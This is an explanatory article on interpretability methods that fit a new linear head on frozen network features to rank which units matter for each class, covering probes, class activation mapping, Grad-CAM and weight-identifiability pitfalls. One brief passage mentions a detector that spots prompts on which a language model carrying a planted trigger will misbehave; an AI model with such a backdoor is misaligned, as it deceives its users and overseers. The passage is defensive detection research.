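# Retraining only the output head of a neural network to find which units matter for each class

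## What does it mean to retrain only the output head?

Retraining only the output head means freezing a trained neural network's parameters up to a chosen layer, discarding the layers after it, and fitting one new linear layer that predicts classes from the activations of the frozen part. The technique is common in transfer learning, where engineers reuse a network trained on one large set of images for a second, usually smaller task. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, also use it. The new layer has one weight for each pairing of an internal unit with a class, and researchers often read the resulting table as an importance map that shows which units drive which class, though whether it shows this depends on what "drive" means.

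### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a stack of layers. The first layer turns pixel values into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one. Each layer does this by taking weighted sums of its inputs and then applying a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A unit is one number in a layer's output, and its activation is the value of that number for a given input, so a unit has one activation for a photograph of a trout and another for a photograph of a bus. In a convolutional network, the dominant design for images in the 2010s, a layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Averaging the grid or taking its largest entry reduces the channel to one number, and the channel then counts as a single unit.

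The head is the network's last layer. For each class, it computes a score, called the logit, as a weighted sum of the activations that reach it plus a constant. The logits are Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, W is the table of weights and b is the list of constants. Each row of W belongs to a class and each column to a unit. The entry in the trout row and unit 40's column is how much the trout logit rises when unit 40's activation increases by one and nothing else changes. The unit's contribution to the trout logit on a particular photograph is that entry times the unit's activation on the photograph. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, ends in 2,048 channels and distinguishes 1,000 classes, so its W has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, or a little over two million entries.

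Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for trout, bus and cat become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The whole head is therefore

softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts the head's weights to reduce the average loss, a measure of error, over a set of labelled examples. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.41 if the photograph shows a trout and about 2.41 if it shows a cat.

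### What freezing changes

In ordinary training, all the layers change together. When only the head is retrained, the parameters up to the chosen layer are frozen, so a given photograph always produces the same activations there, called the frozen features, and only the head's W and b are fitted. The new head simply takes the old one's place if the chosen layer is the last one before the original head. If the chosen layer is earlier, the new head also replaces the layers in between, and the network no longer performs their computations.

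Because the features never change, one can compute them once and store them, which saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, processed about 100 images a second when they ran ResNet-50 and about 6,000 a second when they read saved features from disk.

Freezing the earlier layers also makes the fitting problem convex, so the loss, as a function of the weights, is shaped roughly like a single bowl with no separate valleys. For one photograph, cross-entropy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, minus the logit of the correct class, and this is convex in the logits. With h fixed, the logits are linear in W and b. A convex function of a linear function is convex, and so is an average of such functions. A fitting procedure that keeps going downhill therefore approaches the same lowest loss whatever weights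 it started from, although more than one set of weights may reach it. The argument fails if the earlier layers can also change, because h then depends on their parameters through the nonlinear functions. It also fails for a head with its own hidden layer, which Alain and Bengio gave as a drawback of such heads.

Explanations drawn from a retrained head depend partly on how the head was fitted. *How to Probe* (2025), a study of explanation methods for image models, found that heads fitted with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, led to better explanations than heads fitted to the same frozen features with the softmax loss. The paper describes this result as surprising, because the head only weights and adds frozen features, so one might expect the explanations to be about the frozen network.

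### Thermometers and rankings

Alain and Bengio called linear heads on frozen layers "probes" and compared them to thermometers, placed at many points in a network without disturbing it. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no layer can hold more information about the class than the layer before it, yet a classifier makes its prediction from the deepest layer. Alain and Bengio's explanation was that the layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. They therefore measured each layer by the error rate of its probe, which fell almost steadily with depth. This gave them one number per layer, and they did not use the probes' individual weights.

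Language researchers had used the same set-up slightly earlier. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models.

Reading a linear classifier's weights one unit at a time is different from using the classifier to measure what a whole layer encodes, and in vision it is the older practice. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) tested whether image networks contain "grandmother cells", units that respond to only one kind of object. They took a convolutional layer with 256 filters, fitted a separate linear classifier for each of 20 object classes, and ranked the filters for each class by the size of their weights.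 For "person", the top-ranked filter alone gave half the performance of all 256. Most classes needed around 30 to 40 filters to reach 90 per cent of the full performance, and they concluded that grandmother cells exist for only a few classes.

The best-known single unit comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a language model on Amazon product reviews. They froze the model and fitted a classifier with a penalty that favours small sets of units. The penalty helped when labelled examples were scarce, which suggested that most of the 4,096 units were irrelevant to the task. When they inspected the units' contributions, they found one that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units.

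Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned this practice into a general method for language models. They chose a linear classifier because "the learned weights can be queried directly" for the importance of each neuron, and they ranked the neurons for a given property by absolute weight. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) lists this method among the established ways to rank neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted the classifier to a few neurons, sometimes just one, and looked for more than 100 properties in seven language models. They warned that rigorous conclusions need follow-up analysis. A related method in vision, class activation mapping, uses the head's weights to mark the regions of an image that contribute to a class score.

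A probe's error rate describes a layer, but readers may be tempted to treat a ranked list of units as a description of how the network works, which is a much stronger claim. Belinkov notes that early studies largely took for granted that a linear probe would reveal features the original model uses.

### Three claims in one map

Someone who points to a large weight may be claiming that the unit carries information about the class, that the new head relies on the unit, or that the original network relies on it. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. For example, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Suppose somebody takes a network that sorts photographs into everyday categories, including fish, freezes its lower half, and fits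 a new head to that half for the same categories.

One unit in the frozen layer responds to fingers. Most of the fish in this collection are photographed in someone's hands, so the unit is more active on fish than on buses or chairs, and it carries information about the fish class. This depends only on the unit and the photographs, not on any fitted head. We can test it by checking whether the unit's activation alone separates fish from the other classes better than chance, using labelled photographs that played no part in any fitting. The threshold on the sentiment unit was a test of this kind. The result can change with the collection, since photographs of fish on ice at a market, for example, wouldn't show fingers.

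For some purposes, it is enough that a signal carries information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear detector that identifies, almost without error, the prompts on which a language model with a planted trigger will misbehave. The detector works whether or not the model uses the signal.

Suppose a second unit in the layer responds to fingers almost exactly as the first one does. Fitting may give one of them a large weight for fish and the other hardly any, because either unit adds little once the head uses the other. Both units carry the information, but the new head relies on only one of them. We can test this reliance by changing a unit's activation as it enters the new head and measuring the effect on the fish logit and the head's accuracy. Because the head is linear, the change in the logit can be calculated directly, since setting the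 activation to zero removes exactly the unit's contribution. Dalvi and colleagues tested their neuron rankings this way by keeping only the top-ranked or only the bottom-ranked neurons in the classifier's input, setting the rest to zero, and comparing the accuracies.

The new head was not part of the original network, which had its own layers above the frozen one. Those layers may use scales and fins to classify an image as "fish", with the finger unit having no effect on the result. To find out, one has to put the original later layers back, change the finger unit's activation while a photograph passes through, and measure whether the original fish score changes. Dalvi and colleagues kept this kind of test separate from the one that trains a new head, and also zeroed neurons inside the translation and language models themselves. Radford and colleagues found similar evidence when they held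 the sentiment unit at a positive or negative value during text generation. The model produced reviews with the matching sentiment, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

The new head may have classes that the original network lacked. For example, a network that sorts animals by species has no score for "held by a person", so anyone who claims that it relies on the finger unit has to name some other output that the unit affects.

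Harding's criteria for representation, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), make a similar distinction. Under these criteria, a system represents a feature only if its activations carry information about the feature and the system uses that information to perform its task. Sharkey and colleagues and Barez and colleagues conclude that probes are useful for suggesting hypotheses about what information a system uses, but that testing them requires an intervention.

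This gap has been observed in a trained network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each. In the final layer, linear probes on the tokens of patches that held a shape recovered the count more than 90 per cent of the time, yet replacing such a token with one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two. The experiment shows the mismatch in both directions within one network, but it used artificial images, and it replaced whole tokens, so it does not show whether the same is true of single units.

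In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a truth probe relied on with what the model itself, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, relied on. They split the model's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions at a time. Some features had a large weight in the probe but little influence on the model's true-or-false answer, as judged by its gradient. Removing a set of these shifted the probe's readout by 24 per cent and flipped the model's answer on 6 per cent of statements. Removing features that ranked high on both counts shifted the readout by only 5 per cent but flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap was smaller when the team repeated the test on five resamplings of the data,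 where features that ranked high on both counts flipped 10.5 per cent of answers on average, against 5.9 per cent for those that ranked high only in the probe. A large weight in the probe was therefore some evidence that the model used a feature, but a poor way to find the features with the most effect.

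## How is the new head fitted and turned into a map for each class?

Several choices come before there are any weights to read, and each of them can change the importance map. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose a layer and freeze the network up to that point.
2. Run labelled examples through the frozen part and save the activations. Set some examples aside for validation and others for a final test.
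3. Reduce the activations to one list of fixed length per example, for instance by averaging each channel over the whole image.
4. Standardise each unit by subtracting its mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation, since the size of a weight depends on the unit's scale.
5. Fit the head by minimising the cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights, and use the validation examples to choose the strength of the penalty.
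6. Measure the head's accuracy on the test examples, separately for each class.
7. Compute a score for every pairing of a unit with a class.

### Choosing what to record

A new head fitted to the layer just below the original head is often less accurate than one fitted to an earlier layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) compared linear heads at different depths of vision transformers. When the new images differed from the training images, heads on intermediate layers did better than heads on the last layers. The choice of recording point within a layer also matters. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing a small feed-forward network with its own hidden layer, and researchers usually record the block's output. When the images differed a lot, the hidden activations of the feed-forward network in an intermediate block worked better than the block's output, and when they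 hardly differed, the normalised input to that network did. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which also covers language models, found that choosing the depth and the recording point together gave substantially larger gains than choosing the depth alone.

This choice also determines what counts as a unit. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for units in the language model BERT that distinguish machine-written from human text. They note that some researchers call any coordinate of a block's output a "neuron", while others use the word only for the hidden units of the feed-forward network. A unit-by-unit map is easier to justify for hidden units because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which is not true of the coordinates of a block's output. Blicharz and Grunwald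 still used block outputs, citing evidence that single coordinates there also carry meaningful signals.

Early convolutional layers have far too many activations to use directly. The first residual block of ResNet-50 (a group of layers whose result the network adds to the group's input) outputs 256 channels on a 28-by-28 grid, or 200,704 numbers per photograph, so a head for 1,000 classes would need about 200 million weights. Averaging each channel over the grid reduces this to 256 numbers and about 256,000 weights, but it discards where in the image each unit was active. Alain and Bengio did this for ResNet-50. For Inception v3, another image classifier, they instead kept 1,000 randomly chosen numbers from each layer. A random sample is enough to measure a layer as a whole, but a map built from it would leave out most of the units.

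In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words, and their number varies from text to text. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) fitted a head with five classes, one for each "Big Five" personality domain, using the activations of the last token in each sentence. Blicharz and Grunwald used the activations of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. Averaging the activations over all the tokens is also common.

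The penalty matters most when there are more units than examples, because the head can then fit the training labels perfectly even if the labels are random. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights by adding the sum of their squares, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss. An L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values instead, which sets many weights to exactly zero and gives a sparse head. Researchers fit the head at several strengths and usually keep the one with the best validation accuracy. But two strengths can give nearly the same accuracy with rather different weights, so accuracy may not be enough to decide between two maps. Blicharz and Grunwald chose their L1 strength so that heads fitted to different parts of the data selected similar units, requiring at least 50 per head.

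### When the head barely works

A map can look equally detailed whether or not the head can recognise the classes. Alain and Bengio's results for ResNet-50 show how much this depends on depth. They fitted a head to the raw pixels and to the output of each of the network's 16 residual blocks, and measured how often the head's top answer was wrong on validation photographs:

| Input to the head | Error |
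|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 0.94 |
| Block 7 | 0.76 |
| Block 13 | 0.51 |
| Block 16 | 0.31 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time. The head on the first block was right about 6 per cent of the time, so the block's activations carry some information about the classes. A map made from that head would still have a weight for each of the 256 channels in each of the 1,000 classes, but most of those weights would belong to classes that the head usually gets wrong. It would be a mistake to treat the weights for trout, for example, as an explanation of how the head or the full network recognises trout.

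Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. If 5 per cent of the test photographs show birds, a head that never predicts "bird" is still right about whether a bird is present in 95 per cent of them. Two more useful measures are recall, the share of bird photographs that the head labels "bird", and precision, the share of its "bird" labels that are correct. The F1 score combines the two into one number. No fixed accuracy separates a usable map from an unusable one, so anyone who publishes a map should publish these figures for each class with it.

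*Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) gives a recent example of a weak head. The study averaged the activations at each of five depths of a pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression, the two-class version of a linear head, to detect kidney abnormalities. The best head reached an AUC of 0.605. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training the whole network on the task gave 0.840. A list of the channels with the largest weights for "abnormal" would therefore provide little information about how to detect an abnormality, even though a network of this design can learn to do it.

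The study also fitted heads to an untrained network with random parameters. At the shallowest depth, these heads did as well as those fitted to the pretrained network. Alain and Bengio found a similar effect with handwritten digits, where passing the images through an untrained network reduced the head's error from 8 to 2 per cent. An accurate head therefore does not by itself show that the frozen network learned anything relevant to the classes, so it is useful to compare it with a head fitted to an untrained copy of the network.

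### Three ways to score a unit

If the head works well enough, its weights can be used to score each unit for each class. The simplest score is the absolute weight, but this ignores how active the unit usually is. Multiplying the weight by the unit's mean activation on the class's examples gives its mean contribution. Multiplying the weight by the difference between that mean and the unit's overall mean activation gives how much more the unit adds on examples of the class than on average, which might be called its excess contribution.

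For example, a head might have three units, which respond to fur, wings and sky. The table shows the units' weights for the class "bird", their mean activations and the resulting scores.

| Unit | Weight | Mean on birds | Overall mean | Absolute weight | Mean contribution | Excess contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wing | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.80 | 1.08 |
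| Sky | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The wing unit ranks first on every score. The fur unit ranks second by absolute weight and excess contribution, but last by mean contribution, where the sky unit ranks second.

The sky unit has a large mean contribution because it is very active on bird photographs, but it is almost as active on other photographs. It adds 0.90 to the bird logit on an average bird photograph and 0.84 on an average photograph of any kind, so it does little to distinguish birds. The fur unit has a negative weight, so it lowers the bird logit whenever it is active. It subtracts 0.50 on an average photograph but only 0.10 on an average bird photograph, which gives bird photographs a relative advantage of 0.40. In effect, the absence of fur counts as evidence for a bird. The mean contribution does not capture this because it is averaged only over bird photographs,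 where the fur unit is barely active.

The mean contributions add up to 2.60, the average bird logit on bird photographs before the head adds its constant. The excess contributions add up to 1.54, the difference between the average bird logit on bird photographs and on all photographs. The excess contribution is the better score for finding what makes the head predict "bird" for birds and not for other things.

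The mean contribution also depends on where a unit's scale starts. Suppose we add 10 to every activation of the sky unit and subtract 3 from the head's constant for "bird". The bird logit stays the same on every photograph, but the sky unit's mean contribution rises from 0.90 to 3.90, which puts it ahead of the wing unit. Its excess contribution stays at 0.06. Standardising the activations as in step 4 removes this problem, because every unit then has an overall mean of zero, which makes its mean contribution equal to its excess contribution.

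The excess contribution also has weaknesses. The overall mean depends on the mix of classes in the data, so the difference between the bird mean and the overall mean will be smaller if half the photographs show birds than if a tenth do. The excess contribution also compares birds with an average photograph, when the difficult case may be telling birds from bats. A unit that is very active on owls and inactive on all other birds can get a low average even though it decides the answer for owls. For a single photograph, the unit's contribution on that photograph is a better measure.

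### Class activation mapping

The same weights can show where in an image the evidence for a class lies. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, called this class activation mapping, or CAM. It works on convolutional networks whose last convolutional layer feeds an average over positions and then a single linear head. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of the units' averages. Since both steps only add and multiply by constants, one can apply the weights first, at each position separately, and average afterwards. If f_k(x, y) is unit k's activation at position (x, y) and w_k is its weight for the class, then the map's value at that position is

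M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x, y)

and the average of M over all positions is the class's logit, apart from the constant.

Suppose the last convolutional layer divides a bird photograph into four quarters. The wing unit has an activation of 4 in the top left, 2 in the bottom left and 0 in both right quarters, which averages 1.5. The sky unit has 2 in each left quarter and 4 in each right quarter, which averages 3.0. The fur unit has 0.8 in the bottom left and 0 elsewhere, which averages 0.2. With the weights from the table, the map's value is 5.4 in the top left, 2.6 in the bottom left and 1.2 in each right quarter. These values average 2.6, the same as before. The evidence for "bird" is strongest in the top left, where the wing unit is most active. Real maps have more positions, such as a 14-by-14 grid, and Zhou and colleagues enlarged them to the size of the photograph.

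Zhou and colleagues also ranked the units for each class by weight and looked at the image patches that most strongly activated the top ones. The top units for "Lakeland terrier" responded to dog faces and body fur, and those for "living room" to sofas, tables and fireplaces. The researchers inferred that the network works like a "bag of words", in which each unit detects one part and the head adds up the parts. The ranking makes this plausible for the head, which does only add up contributions. But the ranking uses only the weights, so in the bird example it would not show that the sky unit's contribution is large but nearly constant.

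Averaging each channel, rather than taking its largest value, also affects the map. A network that takes the largest value can score well by finding one distinctive part of an object, whereas averaging rewards finding all such parts. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with each kind of pooling. The two versions named objects about equally well, but the one with averaging located them somewhat better.

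Many networks of the time could not produce these maps without changes. AlexNet and VGG, for example, passed the output of their last convolutional layer through several fully connected layers, so no single weight connected a convolutional unit to a class. Zhou and colleagues replaced those fully connected layers with a new convolutional layer, an averaging layer and a linear head, then trained the altered networks further on 1.3 million photographs. GoogLeNet already ended in an averaging layer and a linear head, but they removed some of its last layers too, because its final grid was only 7 by 7.

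These changes raised GoogLeNet's error from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent and AlexNet's from 42.6 to 51.1, although two extra convolutional layers brought AlexNet's back down to 44.9. The parameters below the head also changed, which is a more serious problem for interpretation because the maps describe the altered network and not the original.

Zhou and colleagues also used the procedure described at the start of this section, fitting new linear classifiers to the averaged activations of their altered GoogLeNet without changing the network further. On photographs of 200 bird species, such a classifier was right 63.0 per cent of the time. Its maps located the bird in 41.0 per cent of images, compared with 5.5 per cent by chance. When they cropped the photographs to the regions marked by the maps and fitted the classifier again, accuracy rose to 67.8 per cent, close to the 70.5 per cent they got with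 boxes drawn by people. The classifier's weights could therefore be used to find regions with useful information about the species, even though the network had not been trained to sort these photographs by species.

### From weights to gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need to rebuild the network by using gradients in place of the missing weights. The gradient of a class's logit with respect to an activation is the rate at which the logit changes as that activation changes, with all the later layers left in place. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over every position in a channel to get the channel's weight. It then sums the weighted channels, as CAM does, and sets negative values to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains.

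If the network ends in an average and a linear head, the gradient at every position is the unit's weight divided by the number of positions. Grad-CAM's weights are then the head's weights, apart from a factor that is the same for all units. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks for which HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical explanations at the last convolutional layer. According to the same paper, Grad-CAM may highlight places the network did not use if the network ends in several fully connected layers.

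Grad-CAM does not change the network, so it does not reduce the network's accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues report a classification error of 30.38 per cent for the original VGG-16 and 33.40 per cent for the version rebuilt for CAM. Grad-CAM on the original network also located the object in the network's top prediction slightly better than CAM did, with an error of 56.51 per cent against 57.20 per cent.

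Unlike a weight, a gradient can differ between photographs if the network has nonlinear layers above the chosen one, and it describes only the effect of small changes. Grad-CAM therefore gives a new set of weights for each photograph, and filling in a table of units by classes would require averaging them over many photographs. The advantage is that these weights reflect the original network's later layers, which a retrained head replaces.

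### Heads that use several layers

A head can also take its input from several layers at once. *Head2Toe* (Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2022) did this to reduce the resources that transfer learning needs. It records activations throughout an image network, averages them over patches of the image and rescales each layer to a common length. This can produce more than a million features, so the method first fits a head only to rank them, using a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. A feature's score is the square root of the sum of its squared weights over all the classes. The method keeps the highest-scoring fraction, chosen by cross-validation, and fits a second head to those features with no penalty.

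Evci and colleagues tested Head2Toe on 19 tasks with 1,000 training examples each. With ResNet-50, it averaged 65.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 57.0 for a head on the last layer and 63.6 for fine-tuning, which retrains the whole network. The gain over the last-layer head was larger on tasks that differed more from the network's original one, because earlier layers still held information that the last layer had lost. Accuracy rose from 47.5 to 84.1 per cent on house numbers, but only from 87.4 to 87.6 on pet breeds, which are close to the original training data.

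They also give a mathematical reason to expect a linear head on many layers to come close to fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the network's weights by a small amount Δw_ij, where i is the unit that the connection comes from and j the unit it goes to. To a first approximation, the output F changes by

Σ_i h_i c_i, with c_i = Σ_j (∂F/∂z_j) Δw_ij

where h_i is unit i's activation and z_j is the total input to unit j. This is a weighted sum of activations from all over the network, which is also what the new head computes. But the coefficients c_i depend on the photograph, and a head's weights do not, so the argument holds only if the coefficients stay fairly similar from one photograph to the next.

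Head2Toe's scores combine all the classes, so they are not an importance map for each class. With ten classes, a unit that has a weight of 3 for one class and zero for the rest scores 3, while a unit with a weight of 1 for every class scores about 3.16. The first unit could be crucial for its class and still rank lower. The weights of the second head are needed to see what a unit does for a particular class.

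Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPIN*, applied a similar idea to text classification with language models. SPIN fits a separate head with an L1 penalty to each layer and divides each unit's absolute weight by the layer's total. It then keeps the smallest set of units whose shares add up to at least a chosen threshold. For example, if a layer has four units with absolute weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, their shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.6 keeps the first two. A final linear head takes the selected units from all layers as input.

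On film reviews, the language model GPT2-XL reached 91.86 per cent accuracy with a head on the last layer and 94.92 per cent with SPIN. The team also compared SPIN's units with units chosen at random. With one unit per layer, SPIN's units gave 93.71 per cent accuracy and the random units 69.90. With 100 units per layer, the figures were 94.63 and 90.98. The weights helped to find informative units, but random units did nearly as well when there were many of them, so information about sentiment was spread widely through the model, beyond the top-ranked units.

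Before selecting any units, Blicharz and Grunwald joined BERT's 12 layers into one list of 9,216 coordinates. They then fitted a single head with an L1 penalty, so that units from different layers were compared directly. They repeated this 15 times for each of six text generators, with different splits of the data, and kept the units selected in at least 80 per cent of the runs. This left 45 to 62 units per generator. A head restricted to these units was 86.5 to 97.2 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 per cent for a separately fitted head that used all 9,216.

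SPIN takes the same share of total weight from every layer, however badly that layer's own head performs. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in SPIN's successor, SIREN, which detects harmful prompts and responses. SIREN multiplies each layer's selected activations by a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the layer whose head has the lowest validation F1 score and 1 for the layer whose head has the highest. In the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, heads on the middle layers did better than the head on the last layer, and the best reached an F1 score of about 79 per cent. Combining the layers gave 86.7 per cent, compared with 83.4 per cent for a specialised safety model fine-tuned from the same base.

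SIREN's final classifier has hidden layers because its designers saw no reason to expect features from different layers to combine linearly, so it doesn't assign each unit a single weight for "harmful". The lists of "safety neurons" come from the linear heads fitted to each layer in the first stage, and those heads don't make the final decision.

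## Can the weights in a map be compared with one another?

Every score in the previous section is computed from the head's weights, so ranking units by these scores assumes that a larger weight marks a more important unit. But many tables of weights can produce exactly the same predictions, and the units may rank differently in each. A penalty or a convention can determine which table the fitting produces, but the map then partly reflects that choice.

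### Only differences between classes matter

Let w_c be the head's weights for class c, with one number per unit, and suppose we add the same list of numbers v to the weights of every class. Every logit then rises by v·h, which is the sum of the entries of v multiplied by the activations. Leaving out the constants, which do not affect the argument, the probability of class c becomes

e^(w_c·h + v·h) / Σ_j e^(w_j·h + v·h) = e^(v·h) e^(w_c·h) / (e^(v·h) Σ_j e^(w_j·h)) = e^(w_c·h) / Σ_j e^(w_j·h)

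which is the same as before. For example, a unit might have weights of 0.5 for trout, 0.2 for bus and −0.1 for cat. Subtracting 1 from each gives −0.5, −0.8 and −1.1, so the unit now appears to count against trout, although no prediction has changed. Adding 10 to each could put the unit at the top of the map for all three classes. The difference between the trout and bus weights stays at 0.3 throughout, and this difference has a definite meaning: if the unit's activation rises by one, the odds of trout against bus go up by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35.

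Simon, Friedman and Hastie (2013) give this derivation in *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression* and point out that the best-fitting weights are therefore never unique without a penalty. The excess contribution is not unique either. In the bird example, adding 10 to the sky unit's weight for every class would raise the unit's excess contribution from 0.06 to 2.06, above the wing unit's 1.08.

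An L2 penalty removes the ambiguity. Suppose a unit's weights over K classes have mean m, and we add d to each of them. The sum of their squares is then

Σ_c (w_c + d)² = Σ_c (w_c − m)² + K(m + d)²

Only the last term depends on d, and it is smallest when d = −m. Since d has no effect on the predictions, the penalty alone determines its value, so each unit's fitted weights sum to zero over the classes. In the trout example the mean is 0.2, so the weights become 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the sum of squares falls from 0.30 to 0.18. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) gives this result for the L2 penalty and notes that without such a rule, comparing the coefficients of different variables for one class is arbitrary.

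Other rules give other maps. *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* (2019) shows that with an L1 penalty, the median of each unit's weights over the classes is zero. Statisticians often choose a reference class and set its weights to zero. *Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) recommends this because it makes the remaining weights unique and easy to interpret as contrasts with the reference class. The table shows the weights under each rule for one unit, whose weight for trout is 3 higher than its weights for bus and cat.

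| Rule | Trout | Bus | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of zero (L2) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Median of zero (L1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat as reference | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout as reference | 0 | −3 | −3 |

All four rows give the same predictions, but a reader might conclude from the L2 row that the unit is evidence against buses, and from the L1 row that it has nothing to do with them. The choice of reference class can also change which units a selection method keeps, as *Fully Bayesian Logistic Regression with Hyper-Lasso Priors for High-dimensional Feature Selection* (2014) notes.

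Without a penalty on the weights, plain gradient descent never changes the sum of a unit's weights over the classes. On one photograph, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h is the vector of unit activations. The probabilities and the labels each sum to one, so the gradients sum to zero over the classes. Random starting values therefore leave a random offset in each unit's weights in the finished map. Subtracting the unit's mean weight over the classes removes it.

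Even when each unit's weights are centred to have a mean of zero across classes, they still depend on which classes are in the list. Suppose a fur unit's weight is 1 higher for any kind of dog than for any kind of vehicle. If the list has one dog and nine vehicles, the centred weights are 0.9 for the dog and −0.1 for each vehicle. If it has nine dogs and one vehicle, they are 0.1 for each dog and −0.9 for the vehicle. The fur unit would look important for dogs in the first map but nearly irrelevant to them in the second.

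A head that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question does not have this freedom, because adding v to its weights changes the probability of "yes". The sign of a weight then shows whether increasing the unit's activation raises or lowers that probability when the other units stay the same. This may be one reason *How to Probe* got better explanations from such heads.

### The scale of a unit

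If we divide a unit's activation by ten and multiply its weights by ten, its contributions stay the same, but its rank by weight can change. Suppose unit A has a weight of 0.8 for trout and unit B has a weight of 0.3. On a photograph where B's activation is 4, B contributes 1.2. If we rescale B this way, its activation becomes 0.4 and its weight becomes 3. B still contributes 1.2, but it now ranks above A.

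The frozen network can contain such changes of scale without affecting its behaviour. Suppose a unit's nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing its incoming weights and its constant by ten divides its output by ten, and multiplying its outgoing weights by ten cancels the effect on the next layer. Two networks that make identical predictions on every photograph could therefore give different maps. Scale also varies widely in practice, as Caples and Neuhaus describe for the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Theory gives no reason to expect this variation, and the suspected cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter.

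Penalizing the weights makes scale matter even more. A unit with a tenth of the activation needs ten times the weight to make the same contribution, which makes its L1 penalty ten times as large and its L2 penalty a hundred times as large. The fitted head will therefore rely less on that unit, so the unit's scale affects the predictions as well as the ranking.

Standardising the activations before fitting avoids this. If a unit has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training examples, the head receives z = (h − μ)/σ. A standardised weight w_z is the change in the logit when the unit's activation rises by one standard deviation. To run the head on the original activations, we expand the contribution:

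w_z z = w_z(h − μ)/σ = (w_z/σ)h − w_z μ/σ

The weight on the original scale is therefore w_z/σ, and the last term goes into the constant. This conversion is exact, but it inflates the weights of units that hardly vary. For example, a unit with a standard deviation of 2 and a standardised weight of 1 gets a converted weight of 0.5, while a unit with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a standardised weight of 0.1 gets 10. The second unit looks twenty times as important as the first, although its typical effect on the logit is a tenth as large.

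*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports a possible case of this in a trained model. Jiang fitted probes to standardised activations, converted the weights back and measured how strongly the activations varied along the resulting direction. In most cases the variation was tens of times higher than along a random direction. In a pretrained Mamba model, a type of sequence model, fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, it was on average no higher. Removing that direction from the running model lowered accuracy by only 0.02 per cent, but Jiang does not count this as evidence about what the model uses, because there was so little variation to remove.

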